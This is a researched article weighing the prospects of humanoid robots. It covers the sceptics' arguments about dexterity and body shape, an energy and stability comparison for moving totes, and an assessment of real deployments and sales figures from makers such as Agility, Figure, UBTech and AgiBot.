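Driverless cars are an awkward precedent for anyone who thinks that humanoids will never work, because they also had years of impressive demonstrations before they became a service. Growth can be rapid once a service starts. Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver by the end of September 2026, after roughly eightfold growth in a single quarter, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026).

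The same precedent is a poor argument for expecting humanoids soon. If the humanoids of December 2025 were about as advanced as Google's car was in 2014, an equal wait of eleven years would end in about 2036, close to the forecast of the sceptic Rodney Brooks. Eleven years is only a rough measure, because Google started work on driverless cars before 2014 and Waymo was carrying passengers before 2025.

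Humanoids could take less time to develop than self-driving cars did. Their developers are starting with much better AI, and the robots can first do jobs behind a barrier, while a car on a public road has to be safe around strangers from the first day.

They could also take longer, because a household robot would have to handle thousands of objects that a car only has to avoid. The investment firm ARK has estimated that a humanoid is 200,000 times more complex than a robotaxi, according to Prof G Media. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this so exactly, but the estimate is striking because ARK's head, Cathie Wood, expects humanoids to transform home life within a few years.

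Cars had another advantage because people will buy one that can't yet drive itself. 苏 reports that Tesla has 1.74 million active subscriptions to driving software that still needs a person to supervise it, and those customers' cars can supply data during ordinary trips. A humanoid that can't yet work is of little use to a factory or a family, so Tesla has to pay for the robots in its academy itself. The closest substitute is to collect data while teleoperating robots in paid jobs, but the maker then has to pay the operator's wages as well as for the machine.

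## The case that the method or the human shape is wrong

Tesla is planning an Optimus Academy on the assumption that robots will become skilful with enough practice and recordings. Some roboticists think today's training methods will never make a robot good with its hands, however much data its maker collects. Others doubt that two legs and five-fingered hands are the right equipment for most jobs. These objections are separate, because putting a robot on wheels doesn't give it a sense of touch, and a robot that could handle anything might still do most jobs better on wheels.

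### Why video may not teach a robot to use its hands

The best-known attack on the method is *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay Brooks published in September 2025. His companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Baxter, a two-armed factory robot. He starts from humanoid makers' promise of a machine that can take over a person's job without changes to the workplace. Such a machine would have to handle objects about as well as people do, and Brooks says the makers agree.

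Engineers have worked on getting robots to handle objects since 1961, when Heinrich Ernst at MIT got a computer-controlled arm to stack blocks. The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s, and suction cups are the main alternative. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

Companies now hope that machine learning will succeed where hand-written mathematics did not, as it has with speech, pictures and text. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they did chores such as folding a T-shirt. Figure announced that it would train its robots on first-person video of people doing everyday tasks.

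Brooks answers that learning worked in those other fields only because engineers had first put the raw signal into a suitable form. Speech software cuts sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image software keeps track of which pixels are neighbours and looks for the same patterns everywhere, so it recognises a cat in the corner as easily as one in the middle. A language model breaks English into word fragments from a set of roughly 50,000 and turns each fragment into a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3). Engineers have nothing comparable for touch. People have long recorded and transmitted sounds, pictures and words, but they have no established way to store a touch and play it back to someone else.

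Human hands rely heavily on touch. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles and takes about four times as long, although she can still see the match and feel forces in her muscles. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure, and others to the faint vibration of an object starting to slip.

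A video records where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Someone holding an egg lightly and someone about to crack it can look the same. Teleoperation is only a little better. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who was then working with Brooks, said that operators get no sense of force from the robot's wrists, feel nothing through its fingers, and can do little more with its hands than open and close them. He guessed that the operators' movements were accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel.

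Brooks also doubts that the robots are learning the right thing. They learn a policy, which uses current sensor readings to choose what the robot should do now. His hunch is that people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. If so, a robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

Brooks's forecast that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away also depends on how long deployment takes. In 2024 he wrote, as quoted by Understanding AI, that he had rarely seen a technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in under ten years. He thinks no laboratory has yet demonstrated real dexterity, so by his reasoning the ten years have not started.

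### How well the touch argument holds up

Several readers challenged Brooks in the comments under his essay. One, a manipulation researcher who signed himself Oliver, pointed out that the woman with the matches had relied on touch all her life, yet found a way to do without it in about 20 seconds. With practice, he argued, she might have become as fast as before. His own group has built soft robot hands that bend to fit whatever they hold and can handle objects for long periods without sensors. But he agreed with Brooks's overall conclusion and expected sensing to matter in the end.

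Another reader pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her independence was remarkable, but that a factory or nursing job would demand much more of her hands. He gave the example of reaching into the pocket of a bag without looking and picking out the right object, a task that a camera outside the bag could not guide a robot through.

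A robot can, however, sense some forces without artificial skin. An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to the current it draws, so software can estimate how hard a finger is pushing. If a joint produces 0.16 newton-metres and the fingertip is 8 centimetres away, the tip pushes with 0.16 ÷ 0.08, or 2 newtons. Friction in the gears makes the estimate less accurate. If the friction could be anything up to 0.04 newton-metres, the estimate could be off by half a newton, which is a lot when holding a crisp. The current also shows only the total load on the joint, not which part of the fingertip is touching the object or whether the object has begun to slip. Brooks told a reader that this is why some of the sensing has to be in the skin.

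Some makers have added such sensors. Atlas has them in its fingers and palms. Brooks himself praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away from it. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements, and its touch sensors record each contact. The wearer feels the forces on the robot's joints, but not the touch on its skin. Brooks had noted in an earlier essay, *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, that some companies' gloves recorded force as well as movement.

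His argument is narrower than the title of his essay suggests. He told one reader that he was objecting to using only ordinary colour cameras, as Tesla and Figure had promised to do. Part of his objection doesn't apply to a company that puts good sensors in its robots' hands. But existing video would still lack touch data, so the company would have to pay people to make new recordings.

Robots have also done more by imitation than Holson expected. In September 2025 he published a list of 15 household challenges. About three and a half months later, the start-up Physical Intelligence had managed ten of them, including peeling an orange, after operators had steered robots through each one many times. The robots succeeded only 52 per cent of the time, Understanding AI reports. It seems that imitation can get a robot through a delicate task without most of what a human hand feels, though robots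 may need a better sense of touch to do so reliably.

### LeCun and Hurst on learning from data

Yann LeCun, who pioneered the neural networks behind much of image recognition, said at AI House Davos in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids "has any idea how to make those robots smart enough to be useful", according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). He called their impressive demonstrations "precomputed". That fits a rehearsed dance, but not the Honor robot that navigated a half-marathon on its own three months later.

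LeCun argues that methods that work for language fail on the physical world. A language model chooses its next word fragment from a fixed list and can give each option a probability, but there is no such list for video. If a camera turns to show the rest of a room, no model can predict what everyone sitting there looks like. A model that has to predict every pixel will produce either a blur or an attractive picture that gets the physics wrong.

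LeCun would instead have the model predict a summary of what will happen and leave out details that nobody could foresee. During training, the software hides parts of a video, and the model learns to predict a compact description of the missing parts instead of the picture itself. LeCun's former team at Meta trained one such model, V-JEPA 2, on about 100 years of video. Engineers then train the model on a much smaller amount of data about how a robot's actions change its surroundings. The robot can use the model to compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. LeCun compares this with a ten-year-old who can clear a dinner table at the first attempt.

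Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich, who shared the stage, thought that predicting pixels could work for narrow tasks with a known starting position. LeCun rejected this outright, but Pollefeys's exception could cover a good deal of factory work, where objects tend to arrive in the same place. The objection to predicting pixels also applies better to systems that generate video, such as Nvidia's Cosmos, than to vision-language-action models, which output movements. LeCun criticizes those models for resembling the expert systems of the 1980s, which worked within the areas that specialists had written down for them but took too much work to extend.

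Brooks and LeCun are both pessimistic about today's humanoids, but they disagree about how much a machine can learn from video. LeCun thinks it can learn most of what it needs to know about the world by watching, before it has a body. Brooks thinks a robot can't learn to use its hands that way. Both could be right, since a robot might learn from video that a dropped glass falls, but not how tightly to hold one.

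LeCun has a stake in the alternative, because he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing it. At the RAISE Summit later in 2026, he said that language models were "completely useless, essentially" for data from real sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He gave this as a reason why there are still no domestic robots, though V-JEPA 2 has not led to one either.

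Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, an unusual ally for the sceptics because he builds humanoids, rejects the idea that more training data is the answer. In MIT Technology Review's October 2026 article, *AI breakthroughs in robotics won't change your life any time soon*, he also said that it was easy to make a robot look like a person and far harder to make it move like one, according to the summary in *Media Monitor*. He estimated that useful work in homes was ten years away. That forecast does Agility little harm, but his view on data is harder to explain by self-interest, because that view contradicts the company's own essay.

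### Brooks's longer timetable

Brooks returned to the subject in two posts in the summer of 2026. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a new research idea needs ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. He estimates that a finished software product then takes another twenty years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. A technology needs more than fifty years of wide use to reshape an economy, by his estimate. He thinks people get their forecasts so wrong because publicity moves much faster than any of this. His example is the self-driving car. In 1987 he heard a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich. He rode in Google's in 2012 and now takes a Waymo in San Francisco, where such cars are still a tiny share of the traffic.

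In the other post, from July, Brooks wrote of "humanoid theater". He said the homes in the videos are film sets with wide walkways, no mess and nobody else around. He kept to his 2018 prediction that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040. He also predicted in 2018 that no robot before 2028 would physically help old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He now expects this to take far longer, which he regrets because he foresees a severe shortage of carers.

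These intervals describe past technologies, so they are a guide to humanoids only if research continues at roughly its old pace. A forecast based on them also depends on where one starts counting, because researchers have worked on robot hands for 65 years but have trained robots on human demonstrations at large scale for only a few.

### Whether a job needs legs and fingers

Even if all the problems with learning were solved, a buyer would still have to choose what shape of robot to buy. Max Goncharov, chief technology officer of RemBrain, said at the 2025 Humanoids Summit that in factories "efficiency means more specialized robots", TechSpot reports. He expected humanoids to do only "a tiny layer of tasks" there.

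Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin said in a discussion published by AIhub (2026) that humanoids were "rarely the correct solution for an application". He holds this view even though he helps to oversee RoboCup, a robot football competition that had 55 humanoid teams in 2026 and will have only humanoid football from 2028. He reasons that to pick up and move a block, a robot on a stable wheeled base mostly has to work out positions, while a robot on legs must also plan forces, speeds and accelerations, because each movement of its arms can upset its balance.

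Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol suggested in the same discussion that several robots of different shapes could together do what a person does, without any of them looking human. The human shape may appeal partly because of how people react to it. Hurst said that a robot arm doing a dance move might just seem "cool", while the same move by a humanoid leads viewers to overestimate its abilities, according to Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026).

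### Moving a tote in three ways

Suppose a warehouse has to move 15-kilogram totes from a shelf to a conveyor belt five metres away. It could buy a two-legged robot or a two-armed robot on wheels. It could also bolt an arm to the floor beside the belt and install a second conveyor to bring the totes from the shelf to the arm.

The two-legged robot has the least margin for error. If a robot weighing 66 kilograms, the average in the IEEE group's survey, holds the 15-kilogram tote half a metre in front of its ankles, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 15 × 0.5 ÷ (66 + 15) metres, or about 9 centimetres. That is more than half the distance to its toes if they reach 15 centimetres in front of its ankles. It can lean back to compensate, but a tote that is heavier than expected could still make it stumble, and it will fall if the motors stop.

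A wheeled robot might weigh 120 kilograms and have a base that extends 30 centimetres in front of its centre. Holding the same tote 70 centimetres from the centre moves the combined centre of mass by about 8 centimetres, which is well inside the base, so the robot stays upright even without power. Unlike the bolted arm, which can't tip over, it could still tip if it braked hard with the tote held high, so its software must limit its speed.

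Energy use follows the same order. Raising the tote by half a metre takes about 74 joules in all three cases. The wheeled robot must also move itself, and if rolling resistance on a smooth floor is 2 per cent of its weight, the five-metre trip takes about 132 joules. Walking should take more. People save energy by storing it in their tendons and reusing it at the next step, but today's humanoids are stiff and depend on powerful motors to keep their balance, as Brooks explains in his dexterity essay. Their leg motors also draw current when the robots stand still with bent knees. The fixed arm moves only itself and the tote, and it runs on mains power, but a feeder conveyor that runs all day for a few totes uses up much of the energy saved.

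The extra energy matters because it drains the battery and heats the motors. Unitree's small G1 humanoid has had to stop to cool down after a few minutes of carrying a light box, according to Understanding AI. The effect on the electricity bill is small. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, enough in principle for some 27,000 of the wheeled robot's trips. Even if motor losses and walking made each trip use twenty times as much energy, the electricity would still be cheap.

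The two-legged robot ought to need fewer changes to the floor than a wheeled robot or a fixed arm, but that advantage is limited. It can use aisles and steps as they are, while a wheeled robot needs a smooth surface, ramps and room to turn. The fixed arm needs bolts, a guard and the second conveyor, all of which are a nuisance to move when the layout changes. But a warehouse that moves goods on trolleys and forklifts already has a floor that suits wheels. Agility also keeps its working robots in enclosures away from people, so its customers have to change the floor anyway.

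The fixed arm is also the hardest to reuse. With new software and a different gripper it can do another job, but only if the work is brought to it. The wheeled robot can go wherever the floor is flat. The two-legged robot could in principle go almost anywhere a person can, which is the main reason to pay for its legs.

An arm and conveyor are the obvious choice for moving a steady stream of totes along a route that won't change for years, while a wheeled robot is better for several jobs in different parts of a flat building. Digit's main job is moving totes, which makes little use of its legs. A customer who chooses Digit for its legs is betting that it will eventually do jobs it can't do yet.

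### What the human shape is good for

Brett Adcock of Figure, quoted by Brooks, has defended that bet by contrasting millions of specialised machines with "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". Biswas accepts that a working humanoid could directly replace a person, using the same rooms and tools. But he says this presupposes "that we have functioning humanoid robots", as quoted by AIhub.

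Car factories show why a company might want such flexibility. According to Boston Dynamics' *Trends in Robotics*, a modern plant makes about 1,000 cars a day, and one assembly line may handle five to ten models, each with thousands of parts and many trims and colours. Building a separate machine to fetch each part would be impractical. This variety is a strong argument for a robot that can recognise and grip many things, but not for legs, because a robot on wheels could fetch the same parts across a flat factory floor.

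Legs are more useful on stairs and rough ground, where ordinary wheels fail. They can also help in narrow spaces. A tall wheeled robot that doesn't actively balance needs a wide or heavy base to reach a high shelf safely, while a two-legged one can stand on a patch of floor not much bigger than its feet. Old houses have many stairs and tight corners, so the case for legs is stronger in the home than in the warehouse, though the home is also where a fall would do the most harm.

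Five fingers are useful for tools designed for human hands, such as scissors and spray bottles. In a factory, an engineer can often avoid the need for fingers by attaching the tool directly to the robot's arm. But a household robot would need dozens of tools, and its owners would want to use them too.

Makers also value the human shape because it lets robots learn from recordings of people. Figure says that its robots' viewpoints and movements are close enough to ours to transfer skills directly from everyday video. If a robot's arms and hands have human proportions, software can match its wrists and fingers to those of the person in the video, whereas a two-jawed gripper has no obvious counterpart for most of the fingers. But this advantage comes from human-like arms, hands and camera positions, so a robot with a human-like upper body on wheels would keep nearly all of it, except when the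 person in the video is climbing or using a pedal. Brooks's objection would also apply to that robot, because video doesn't record touch.

The human shape's advantage may shrink if robots with different bodies can share what they learn, because a company could then train on humanoids and sell simpler robots. Nvidia says its GR00T 2 model can already transfer skills between robots with different bodies, and Google DeepMind wants a single AI model to run many kinds of robot, according to Rogers in *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots*.

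### Makers that chose wheels or simpler hands

Sanctuary AI, which had been developing a general-purpose humanoid called Phoenix, put the eighth generation on a wheeled base in 2025. According to thinkstack101's *Humanoid Robots Mega-Roundup (2025 → 2026)*, customers had told the company that two legs can be too fragile to hold the torso steady for precise and safe work. Sanctuary had reason to keep the legs if customers wanted them, so this is useful evidence. Understanding AI describes wheels as a popular choice in the industry, since they are cheaper to design and make.

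Brooks chose wheels from the start for the warehouse robots at his current company, Robust.AI, so he too is defending his own product. He recalls investors asking why he bothered when everyone knew humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years.

Agility has kept Digit's legs but given it claw-like grippers. Tesla is still pursuing human-like hands for Optimus, although Musk has said that the hand and forearm "are the majority of the engineering difficulty of the entire robot", Prof G Media reports. Grippers avoid most of that difficulty but can't do jobs that need fingers.

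Brooks expects plenty of humanoids within fifteen years, but not ones that look like people. He predicts that they will have wheels for feet, one to three arms, and often simple jaws or suction cups for hands, and that some will have cameras in their palms. He thinks people will still call them humanoids, much as "flying car" has come to mean an electric helicopter that can't drive on a road. The IEEE group's survey already includes some robots on wheels. If such machines sell well, the industry could claim that humanoids have arrived even though the machines would fit Brooks's prediction.

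## What humanoid robots do at work today

A few humanoid robots already do routine paid work. Most of them move boxes or load parts at one fixed station, and most of the published figures come from the companies that make the robots.

### Digit at GXO

The longest record of humanoid robots at work comes from a GXO warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Mobile robots bring totes to Agility's Digit, which lifts them onto a conveyor. Agility's software coordinates each handover. GXO began with a trial in late 2023 and signed a multi-year agreement in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Agility's working robots have so far stayed in enclosed cells, away from employees.

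In November 2025, Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) reported that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at the site, but it didn't give the number of robots or the hours they had worked. Agility's October 2026 investor slides list three robots at GXO, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

If the count began with the June 2024 agreement and the warehouse ran five days a week, Digit moved about 270 totes a day. That would be 34 an hour for one robot on an eight-hour shift, or 11 an hour each for three robots. Digit can work faster than that, since it takes only about a minute to carry a basket across part of a Schaeffler factory. The robots at GXO may have spent much of the period waiting for totes or out of service, or there may have been only one at first. GXO was still citing the 100,000 figure in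 October 2026, eleven months later, so the public total doesn't show what Digit did in its second year.

Agility also reports about 98 per cent accuracy at GXO "while on-task". If that means two totes in every hundred go wrong, a robot moving 60 an hour would make more than one mistake an hour. The percentage doesn't show how many of these mistakes Digit corrects itself and how many need intervention.

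The logistics company GXO plans to put the humanoid robot Digit into two more warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, from early 2027. GXO has two years' experience with Digit and would be unlikely to expand its use if the robot were useless. But its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that humanoids have not yet brought the company a clear return, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026).

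GXO is also trying other makers' robots. In November 2026 it signed a letter of intent with Apptronik for up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) says the deal is subject to successful trials, and 商傳媒 reports that the two companies must first meet agreed targets for productivity and safety. Apollo has reached 96 per cent of the human benchmark in tests of jobs such as kitting (collecting the items that belong in a set). The first robots should arrive in late 2027.

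### Schaeffler, Toyota and Amazon

Digit has loaded and unloaded a washing machine at car-parts maker Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, since early 2025, according to Carstens in *Welcome aboard Robo*, an article on Schaeffler's website. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes a similar job at the company's South Carolina factory, where Digit carries 25-pound baskets of new parts from a stamping press to a conveyor. It works behind a plexiglass barrier because it can't detect people nearby. It does two four-hour shifts, with a break to recharge.

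Digit could carry 480 baskets a day, or more than five tonnes, if the minute for each trip includes the walk back, and closer to half that if it doesn't. A person used to do this tiring job, and the factory promoted them to supervisor.

Before Digit starts work, Agility's engineers map the area and set up the task on site. They specify where the robot should pick objects up, where it should put them down and what kind of object to expect. Digit then handles its own walking and balance.

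Schaeffler and Agility disagree about how many Digit robots work in Schaeffler's American plants. Schaeffler said three in December 2025 and again in July 2026, while Agility's slides list eight, Nexithon Technologies reports. Carstens also calls the work a "pilot project", although Agility counts Schaeffler as a commercial customer. Schaeffler has a financial interest in humanoid robots, because it owns a minority stake in Agility and wants to sell parts to humanoid makers.

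Schaeffler plans to use hundreds of humanoids by 2030, many of which may have wheels instead of legs. In 2026 it agreed to take a four-digit number of wheeled robots by 2032 from a company called Humanoid, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). The first phase runs from December 2026 to June 2027 at two German sites. The robots will handle boxes during live production at one site, and the other will start with a three-month demonstration. Humanoid will also buy actuators from Schaeffler, so Schaeffler may have made the deal partly to win a customer.

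Toyota's Canadian manufacturing company contracted for seven Digits after a pilot and was deploying three of them in April 2026. The online retailer Mercado Libre has signed an agreement for a site in San Antonio, Texas, and said it was excited to test the robot. Neither company has given an output figure comparable to GXO's tote count.

Amazon invested in Agility in 2022 and has tested its Digit robot on moving empty totes. Agility's chairman, Damion Shelton, listed Amazon as a customer in Senate testimony in March 2026. When GeekWire asked in June whether Amazon was an active customer, an Agility spokesperson did not confirm it, saying instead that the two companies "have completed multiple pilots" and that Agility looked forward to working with Amazon again once the next Digit was ready.

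### What 65,000 hours and "hundreds" of robots mean

Agility reports that Digit has operated for more than 65,000 hours in real workplaces. A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so this equals about 32 person-years, or about eleven people working full-time over the three years since the first warehouse trials. GXO's 150,000 employees together work 65,000 hours in less than half an hour.

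Agility's total of 65,000 operating hours is valuable to engineers because that much walking will expose faults that no laboratory test would reveal. But the robots may not have produced useful output in every hour, and the total seems to include pilots as well as paid deployments. Agility gave the same figure in June and November 2026.

Agility's count of "nine customer sites" may include some where its Digit robot is not yet working. Crowe describes Digit as deployed at all nine. According to 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026), which reports on the company's filing with the US securities regulator, Digit was in use at these sites or soon would be. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* likewise refers to "deployment commitments" at nine facilities.

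Some websites put the number of working robots in the hundreds. Robots in Life states that Agility has shipped 300 Digits and that most are going to Amazon, which is hard to reconcile with Agility's answer about Amazon. Such figures may partly reflect old plans. Fortune reported in July 2024 that Agility would roll out hundreds of robots and planned thousands for the following year.

In *Agility Robotics*, Sankar (2026) analyses the filing and finds much less activity. At the only price the filing discloses, robot sales revenue in 2025 equals about seven machines, and a single Agility investor bought five robots. Revenue from the category that includes subscriptions would cover at most about 25 robot-months at the planned rate for the next Digit, or about two robots for a year. Fifty robots at that rate all year would have brought in 24 times as much. Customers may pay less for the current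 version, but a modest discount would not explain the gap.

Agility had $15.9 million of equipment on its books at the end of 2025, mostly deployed robots. If each cost about $150,000 to build, that would be roughly 100 robots. The number could be higher, because Agility had already written off part of their cost, or lower, because each one probably cost more than $150,000 to build. The accounts therefore suggest that Agility had dozens of robots, or a little over a hundred, and that many of them earned little or nothing in 2025.

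### Figure at BMW

Two of Figure AI's robots worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for 11 months. They ran for just over 1,250 hours between them and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, according to 钛媒体, which cites Assembly Magazine. That is about one part for every 50 seconds of operation.

The pace is respectable, but the robots didn't keep it up for long each day. Together they ran for about 114 hours a month, while one factory employee works about 174, so each robot worked about a third of a full-time worker's hours. Figure also kept its own staff at the plant to maintain the robots, so BMW did not need a maintenance team. The output figures don't include the cost of this support.

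Figure says its robots helped produce 30,000 cars. They loaded about 90,000 parts, or about three per car. The claim is accurate, but a reader could easily think the robots did much more.

BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) describes the Spartanburg work as a success. For its first European pilot, at its Leipzig plant, BMW chose a different robot, AEON, from the Swiss-based robotics unit of the technology company Hexagon. AEON had its first test there in December 2025, and BMW planned another for April 2026 before the full pilot began in the summer. One of AEON's jobs is assembling battery modules. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Figure's newer robot has moved on to choosing parts and putting them in order for the assembly line, which varies more than loading the same sheet metal.

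### UBTech and AgiBot in Chinese factories

Several carmakers use UBTech's Walker S robots to carry, stack and sort boxes and to check quality. Unlike most humanoid makers, UBTech publishes a comparison of its robots with human workers. Prof G Media reports that the company admits its robots are at best half as productive as people, but the same article also describes them as 30 to 50 per cent less efficient. These descriptions conflict, because a robot that is 30 per cent less efficient does 70 per cent of a person's work.

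UBTech's chairman, Zhou Jian, said in late 2025 that the efficiency of the company's robots at structured handling jobs had risen during the year from 30 per cent of a worker's to about 45 per cent, 钛媒体 reports. "At best half" was therefore a fair description at the time. In August 2026 Zhou put the figure at 60 per cent, and 80 per cent in some settings.

This is fast progress, but UBTech measured it internally, and the figures apply only to carrying and sorting stations that its engineers have tuned. Zhou also said that major customers had placed repeat orders. So far these have been for a few dozen robots at a time, for further testing. Such orders are stronger evidence than a first order, but much weaker evidence than a carmaker assigning a whole job to the robots.

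A robot that works at 60 per cent of human speed can still be useful if it works longer. It would need 13 hours and 20 minutes to do what a person does in eight hours, so it could keep moving boxes into the night if they aren't needed sooner. On a moving assembly line, each task has to be done on time, so the factory would have to slow the line or buy a second robot.

On 23 June 2026, AgiBot put several of its G2 robots to work in a public test at a Nanchang factory owned by the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, and broadcast the production line live for six days. DoNews' *产业狂欢之下的冷思考* (2026) treats the broadcast as proof that humanoids have commercial value in industry, but gives no figures for output, errors or interventions.

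A live broadcast shows failures that an edited clip can leave out, but in six days each robot could have run for at most 144 hours, so a fault that stops a robot once a month might not have appeared. Viewers also can't see whether someone off camera is helping, or how much preparation the station needed.

Nexithon Technologies reports better results from a shorter trial. In eight hours, PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error, or about 285 an hour, and cut the cycle time for a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. On these figures, humanoids are not always slower than the process they replace.

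The perfect score doesn't rule out two or three interventions a shift, though it makes a much higher rate unlikely. If the robot's true error rate were one in 760 tasks, or roughly one error every two hours and forty minutes at its speed, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 2,283 tasks without a mistake.

AgiBot has also put a robot on a battery line at the carmaker SAIC-GM, where it picks up battery cells and loads them. In most of these factory jobs, as in Digit's, the same kind of object arrives at a known place and the robot moves it to another known place.

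### Who buys humanoid robots

Makers shipped about 16,500 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to a Smart Analytics Global estimate cited in Modern Robotics & A.I. Chinese companies accounted for about 97 per cent. AgiBot shipped around 4,900, UBTech 4,500 and Unitree 4,400. Agility's whole fleet is tiny by comparison, but some of the shipped robots may not be doing any work.

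The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, including half-size robots and robots on wheels. More than 60 per cent went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, and another 19 per cent went to guiding visitors and helping shoppers. Manufacturing took 12.8 per cent and warehousing 4.9 per cent, about 3,900 robots in total, and some of those were probably for trials.

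Data-collection centres buy robots to record demonstration data, which developers then use to train other robots. This is real use of the machines, but it depends on investors continuing to pay for better robots, and it doesn't show demand from factories or shops.

Helen Fang of the bank HSBC visited suppliers in Beijing and put half of China's demand in factories, 30 per cent in government and private programmes and 20 per cent in exhibitions and demonstrations, according to Nexithon Technologies. Her share for factories is almost three times Counterpoint's share for factories and warehouses combined. The two may define factory demand differently. For example, one might include a robot that a carmaker buys for a training centre while the other does not.

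Estimates of the number at work are lower and rougher. The founder of the robotic-hand maker LinkerBot told Bloomberg in October 2026 that companies had installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but that the number working was only in the low thousands. He thought buyers had wanted most of the others for entertainment. A McKinsey consultant told the Wall Street Journal that only about 200 were in factories, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*. These estimates may be based on different definitions of work, but both imply that most humanoids don't work in factories.

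Government policy also affects who buys. A Chinese notice of June 2026 set a goal of putting humanoids into routine use in a first group of workplaces by the end of the year, with capacity to deploy about 10,000. A factory that buys robots to help meet a national goal might not have bought them for their output alone. Jiao Jichao, a vice-president of UBTech, has said that general shipment totals mean little and that the better test is whether customers use the robots on site and buy more. UBTech ranks second in the world by quarterly shipments, so he is not making excuses for poor sales.

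### What happened to rents

Renting humanoids out for performances was one of the first ways to make money from them. After Unitree's robots appeared on the Spring Festival Gala in early 2025, the rent for one peaked at 30,000 yuan a day. In October 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported that typical rents for performances had fallen from about 20,000 yuan a day in early 2025 to the low thousands or less, a drop of 80 to 90 per cent. TMTPost (钛媒体) reports that it was not unusual for a rental robot to be switched on for fewer than ten days a month.

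Demand for robots at events seems to have grown even as rents fell. China's state broadcaster expected the rental market to exceed 10 billion yuan in 2026, about ten times its size in 2025. If the market grows tenfold while rents fall by 80 to 90 per cent, customers must be renting robots for 50 to 100 times as many days. This is a rough calculation from a forecast, but it suggests that the supply of robots rose even faster than demand for shows. New robots also became much cheaper, which would have pushed rents down anyway.

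If a robot that sits unused for twenty days a month could do useful work in a factory or warehouse, its owner would presumably rent it out. Many of these robots were built to dance and may not have suitable hands, so they don't represent every humanoid. But their idle days show that many owners have found no other use for them between performances. Second-hand prices also suggest that humanoids have few other uses. Prototypes that cost 300,000 to 800,000 yuan in 2024 and 2025 were selling for 30,000 to 60,000 yuan in 2026.

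CAICT warned against confusing shipments with continuous use, and letters of intent with payment and repeat orders. Rental prices are useful for avoiding both mistakes because they show what customers will pay to use a robot for a day now, whereas a purchase may reflect what the buyer hopes the robot will do later.

### Robots in homes

Even fewer humanoids work in homes than in factories. 1X has been taking orders for Neo in the United States, but Modern Robotics & A.I. reported no confirmed customer deliveries as of 30 November 2026. Nobody can yet use data from ordinary households to calculate how much of Neo's work is teleoperated. The best evidence is still its October 2025 launch, when a person was steering it.

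The share of time a robot is teleoperated limits how many homes one operator can serve. One person can look after at most two robots that each need an operator half the time, or ten that need one a tenth of the time. In practice the number would be lower, because robots will sometimes need help at the same moment. A service that needs one operator for every two robots is closer to remote domestic work than to automation, though a household might be happy with clean dishes either way.

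Weave's laundry robot has a narrower job because it handles only the folding. It can't manage bedding or inside-out clothes, so the owner still has to sort the laundry and fold the largest and most awkward pieces by hand. The robot could still save time for a family with a lot of T-shirts.

In June 2026 UBTech launched the U1, a lifelike humanoid meant as an emotional companion for the home. It isn't designed for chores, so good sales would be little evidence of progress in housework. Prof G Media cites a survey in which 60 per cent of American adults had no interest in a robot to help around the house. People often change their minds once a product works, but for now makers can't assume that every household wants one.

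### What a customer should ask for

Companies like to publish running totals, such as totes moved or hours worked. These can only go up, and they don't tell a buyer what one robot will do in a shift. According to Nexithon Technologies, no company publishes the totes each robot moves per hour, the hours each robot works, its uptime or the share of tasks that need a person. A buyer could work out most of what matters from three numbers:

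- **Output per hour** is the number of items the robot handles correctly, divided by all the hours in which it was supposed to be working. It should include time lost to charging, waiting for help and repairs.
- **Interventions per hour** should include remote help as well as visits by staff, along with the average time each one takes.
- **Hours between failures** is the total running time divided by the number of breakdowns. The buyer also needs to know how long a repair takes.

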